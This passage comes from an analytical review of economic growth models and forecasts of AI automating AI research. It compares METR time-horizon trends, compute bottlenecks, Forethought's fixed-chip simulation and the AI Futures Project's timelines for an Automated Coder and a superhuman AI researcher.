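Let A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that A is 1, and suppose that AI improves only A₂:

| Growth in A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Rise in A from a further 1 percent rise in A₂ |
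|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.50 percent |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 0.33 percent |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09 percent |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01 percent |

The last column gives the factor that multiplies the strength of the loop. A loop that would have a strength of 2.4 if every gain in A₂ fed through fully to A starts at 1.2 here and falls to 0.8 by the time A₂ has doubled. The acceleration ends when A has risen by only 17 percent.

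Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are inexpensive to check, as when engineers make finished models run faster. They expect it to help least with new network designs, whose value may not be clear until someone pays for a large training run. Results in the NanoGPT contest are inexpensive to check, so agents might do even worse on typical research.

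AI could also get better at AI research without getting better at much else. The feedback needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Suppose each doubling of A adds 4.5 points on tasks like optimising code, but on other work the first doubling adds 4.5 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The loop could accelerate for as long as A kept doubling, while performance on the other work never rose by more than 9 points in total. Gains on the other work could shrink like this if those skills depended on scarce data. However, a narrow system might discover methods that learn from far fewer examples, and the broad skills would then catch up.

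This possibility makes METR's findings at Anthropic harder to interpret, because they mostly concern tasks with clear answers. Progress on those tasks may have doubled while progress on vaguer work did not.

### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

One index of capability can't show whether AI labour is getting cheaper or learning to do more kinds of work. In Tadepalli's model, where self-sustaining acceleration requires both, research effort has two limits. Even with unlimited AI labour, it can't exceed

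human research effort / (share of tasks only people can do)^2.56

where the exponent assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, research effort can rise at most 5.9-fold, and if it can do 90 percent, about 370-fold. But effort also can't exceed human and AI labour added together. A company whose chips supply only as much labour as its staff can at most double its research effort, however many tasks AI has mastered.

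Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the range of tasks AI can do is growing quickly enough. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, and the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. His central estimate of the return is 1.07, counting only staff as a research input. His alternative estimate, which also counts experimental compute, is 0.80, below the threshold.

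His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the NanoGPT results, in which cheaper agents would have helped only a little but more capable ones a great deal. His estimate of the growth in capability may be too high. It depends on METR's tasks, which have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and on the distribution of the longest tasks. When he fits that distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, instead of only those longer than four, the capability return drops from 3.45 to about 1.4.

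He also assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so that doing it cheaply is as good as doing it outstandingly well. This did not hold on NanoGPT, where a bigger budget did not produce better ideas. If much of AI research is like this, cheaper AI labour contributes less than his model implies, and the chance of acceleration is lower than the 49 percent he found in his simulations.

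## What the models predict for timelines

A forecaster who uses a growth model to predict a date has to decide which inputs will keep growing and which will limit the others. Published forecasts differ widely on this. One treats compute as the only limit on research. Another holds chips fixed and attributes further progress to AI labour, and a few let chips, money, software and labour all affect one another.

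### Compute as the driver

Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, from compute alone. They also forecast a stricter version that requires 80 percent reliability. With H for the horizon, the derivation has four steps:

1. H depends only on effective compute, A × T. One percent more effective compute raises H by s percent.
2. Algorithms follow Jones's equation, but with experimental compute as the only research input: dA/dt = k × E^λ × A^(1−β). In the long run, A grows r times as fast as E.
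3. The growth rate of H is therefore s × (growth rate of T + r × growth rate of E).
4. If a company splits its compute between training and experiments in constant shares, T and E both grow as fast as the total, and

growth rate of H = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, H and research compute both grew at steady rates, which fits the formula only if s stayed constant. If s remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of H, so H takes twice as long to double.

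The paper's numbers come close to reproducing the past trend. It puts s at about 0.45 and uses an r of 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI. If research compute grows 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did between 2022 and 2025, H doubles every 7.2 months. METR had measured seven. Slower growth in compute gives:

| Growth in research compute per year | Doubling time of H | Growth of H over five years |
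|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold (OpenAI, 2022 to 2025) | 7 months | 330-fold |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth in chip sales) | 10 months | 58-fold |
| 1.9-fold (half of OpenAI's rate, in logarithms) | 14 months | 18-fold |
| 1.36-fold (spending grows only as fast as the economy) | 31 months | 4-fold |

To test whether s is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes that share the same algorithms, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in log H within the groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The Llama models were all trained on the same text, so the amount of text per parameter varied with size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent.

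That is fairly good support for step 1. It has no bearing on step 2, the more important step, because the model gives researchers no role. An appendix adds human labour and finds that halving the growth of compute would then slow H by about 45 percent instead of 50. The appendix mistakenly gives labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, but with the weights corrected the figure is still about 47 percent. The model also leaves out AI labour, which could grow much faster than staff. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until AI can accelerate research without more hardware.

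With the slowdown after about 2028 that OpenAI's spending forecast implies, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. There is also weak evidence in the data that s falls as compute grows. If it does, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

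### METR's figures for November 2026

A year later, horizons were growing much faster than the model's past trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought it to only about seven hours by November 2026.

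The difference is less dramatic from a later starting point. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the best measured horizon in January was about five hours. Extending the old trend from there gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and her median forecast was 24 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but METR measured it on different tasks.

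A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27. The date of a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then depends on how fast H doubles from now on:

| Doubling time from November 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| 7 months | June 2028 |
| 14 months | December 2029 |
| 30 months | Mid-2033 |

On METR's tasks, the original date of 2033 now looks much too late. It would hold only if growth dropped immediately to the pace in the last row, which in the formula corresponds to compute growing only 1.36-fold a year. OpenAI forecast that compute would keep growing near its old rate for at least another year.

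The starting level is uncertain, however. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. That would change the first date in the table by only about four months, but the last by three years.

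### Why horizons might be growing faster

Growth in compute would fit the model best as an explanation and may well have contributed, but it can't account for the whole change unless s or r has risen too. In the model's formula, a doubling time of 3.6 months requires research compute to grow almost 14-fold a year, far more than the fourfold growth in OpenAI's computing power. A company that kept its training runs the same size would have to expand its experimental compute more than 200-fold a year.

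The choice of tasks could also make growth look faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced part of the task set in January, and the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 as a result. METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, so the longer tasks added in November were needed.

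The same proportional increase in the time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, it hardly rises. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably inflated growth in the horizon while models were passing through that range, roughly between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It doesn't explain the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours, where difficulty increases steadily again.

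If changes in the tasks explain the speed-up, compute and capability could still be linked, but Whitfill and colleagues would have to re-estimate the link. Their derivation starts from a steady trend in H, and Fithian's result suggests that part of that trend came from how H is measured.

New training methods seem a better explanation. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The timing also fits, since METR's 89-day doubling time covers models from 2024 onwards, and there was no clear evidence before early 2025 that AI made engineers more productive. The newer doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no shorter. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute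 spending. It has not slowed much so far.

A new method could make the model's calibration wrong in two ways, but in both cases horizon growth would still depend on compute. If the method raised A once, H would grow faster for a while and then return to growing in proportion to compute. If it made horizons permanently more sensitive to effective compute, s would be higher and the predicted dates would be earlier, but slower compute growth would still delay them. Halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2028 instead of September 2027.

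AI assistance would contradict the mechanism itself, because under step 2 labour cannot speed up research. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's faster progress is therefore the strongest evidence against the model, but it is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

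Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as the figures require. In his earlier calculation, AI had to make each researcher seven times as fast to explain most of the acceleration. The same model implies that Anthropic would then rather dismiss 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their team's compute, to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies that current models make them only about 1.3 times as fast. This understates the total effect of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and the result may not apply to Anthropic. But 1.3 is far below 7, and if the true speed-up is near the low end, experiments matter almost as much as Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

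It is also unclear how well METR's tasks represent research. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR-style tasks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. An estimate that is 33 times too high puts the date off by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace and three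 years at the old one.

### AI research on fixed chips

Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labour, which is the only input that grows in Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The simulation starts on the day AI takes over all AI research, whenever that is, and keeps the stock of chips constant from then on. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as a human researcher and thinks 30 times as fast.

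This makes research labour 900 times as large, but the initial speed-up is far smaller because experiments stay fixed and parallel work overlaps. With λ at 0.6 and equal weights on labour and experiments, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, since it involves no duplication, so progress is about 15 times as fast overall. Surveys of small groups of AI researchers imply factors of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

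After the initial jump, the length of each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r already includes the effect of fixed experiments, like the combined return in the earlier examples. It ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 that depends on several large adjustments to an estimate for image recognition. p measures how much faster software progress becomes when parallel labour increases, and its median is 0.3. At these medians, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, so progress accelerates very slightly.

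The acceleration also ends early. The simulation reduces r by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further. If that limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, when efficiency has risen about 70-fold. Progress slows from that point on.

Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from all the ranges and counted how often several years of progress fit into a short period. A "year of progress" means the total progress of a typical recent year. Half of that progress comes from chips, so three such years require six years' worth of software improvements.

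| Version of the simulation | 3 years in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With time to retrain models | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation beforehand | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The last version gives higher chances of extreme outcomes largely because it starts earlier, when returns are better and the limits are further away. None of the versions limits how much work can be done in parallel, and all assume that labour can partly replace experiments.

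### Where the efficiency limits come from

The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two parts, which total 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. One part is the gain from matching the human brain's efficiency. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ by adulthood. The gain would therefore be four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six.

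They then list ways in which software could learn more efficiently than people do:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| No biological constraints on the design | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
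| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlap, so they cut it to 10¹⁰.

The largest entry applies Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to the brain, treating synapses as parameters and each second of life as one piece of data. A brain then has about 10¹⁴ parameters and only 10⁹ pieces of data, so by Chinchilla's ratio it is far too large for its data. The ratio comes from language models trained on text, and nobody knows whether anything like it holds for brains. The three entries about data also assume that suitable data exists or that AI can make it, and outside programming and mathematics, getting that data may be the hardest part. For comparison, the largest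 gain in training efficiency found on record was about 100-fold, for GPT-2 over three years.

The 57 percent estimate for three years of progress in one year depends less on these guesses than the 18 percent estimate for ten years does. Three years of progress take only three factors of ten in effective compute, which is well within even the lowest limit. Ten years take ten factors of ten, so the limits must be far away and returns must stay high almost until software reaches them. Thirty years would take 30 factors of ten, and Davidson and Houlden rule that out unless AI finds an entirely new approach.

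METR's findings at Anthropic are relevant to the simulation's starting point, though the simulation gives no calendar date. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and software accounted for half of progress and is the only part that has sped up, then software progress must be 2.4 times as fast as before. That is already above the low end of the range Davidson and Houlden set for full automation.

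Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before, because AI is better at research than he had realised. He has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He argues that a speed-up of about two from extra labour rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, such as those that cap the speed-up at 1.5 or 2, but not a bottleneck that appears later, when labour has grown much more. That seems right if the speed-up did come from labour, which Tadepalli disputes.

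### Models that combine the inputs

Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy took a broader approach. According to Forethought, the report's model covers spending on compute and research on both hardware and software, and has AI automating research gradually. His central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. Partial automation makes the transition smoother than in a model that starts with full automation, because AI has already made many of the easier advances by the time it can do everything.

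Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) puts a similar account of AI inside a model of the whole economy. Investors choose how much to spend on chips and research, and expanding quickly costs extra. Automation raises output, which funds further investment. Users set the main assumptions, so GATE produces scenarios instead of a single date. Both models depend on an estimate of the effective compute required for full automation, which nobody has a reliable way to measure.

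The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to infer this figure from trends. Its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, simulates growth in compute, research labour and software together. The main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first set the effective compute for this milestone by choosing the time horizon such an AI would need.

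That choice has a large effect. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of work to one, and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. He made the change partly because he found Opus 4.6 impressive.

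Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, suppose that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derive from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

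The three methods gave similar dates in the full model, but the authors still disagreed. Their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070. They also began to simulate the training runs needed to use software improvements, which made very fast accelerations less likely.

METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the model's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development on purpose. At this more demanding milestone, a company would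 rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world replace its AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matches METR's estimate. The median date for the superhuman researcher is then February 2027, while simple extrapolations of other trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model had assigned very low probability to the futures that this method keeps, and the method treats the whole surprise as the result of faster automation instead of measurement error. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.2, which is what the authors assume for May. Requiring the simulations to match the May figure as well makes the forecast slower.

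Other evidence also points to a slower pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, described AI taking over research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, later revised to 75 percent. It also predicted that slower growth in training compute and staff would slow progress further, before counting any help from AI. Yet by the calculation based on METR's report, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be true if AI has only recently become useful for research, but it is odd for AI's contribution to be ahead of the scenario when the progress it is supposed to accelerate is behind.

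Tadepalli accepts that METR's findings are evidence of faster automation of AI research. He objects to the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts at nearly everything, because this could depend on collecting data outside AI research. METR did not study that step, and a shortage of such data would delay it however fast AI research became. He also notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026, which would have been hard if AI assistance already determined which company leads, since Google DeepMind's reported gains from research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

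The dates in the table refer to different milestones, so they are not direct alternatives.

| Model | What is held fixed | Source of diminishing returns | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | The split between training and experiments; AI labour plays no part | Ideas get harder to find, and compute grows more slowly after about 2028 | One-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 |
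| Forethought's simulation (2025) | The stock of chips, after full automation | Ideas get harder to find, parallel work overlaps, and software approaches a limit | About a 60 percent chance of three years' progress within one year of full automation |
| Davidson's model (2023) | The effective compute that full automation needs | Ideas get harder to find in both hardware and software, and people still do some tasks | About three years from 20 percent to full automation of cognitive work |
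| GATE (2025) | Settings the user chooses, including the compute that full automation needs | Research gets harder, and fast investment costs extra | Scenarios, with no single date |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | The effective compute that an Automated Coder needs | Ideas get harder to find, compute and staff grow more slowly, and new models take time to train | Automated Coder between November 2027 and January 2030, by the authors' medians |
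| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | METR's estimate of AI's current contribution, in the filtered version | The same as in August | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
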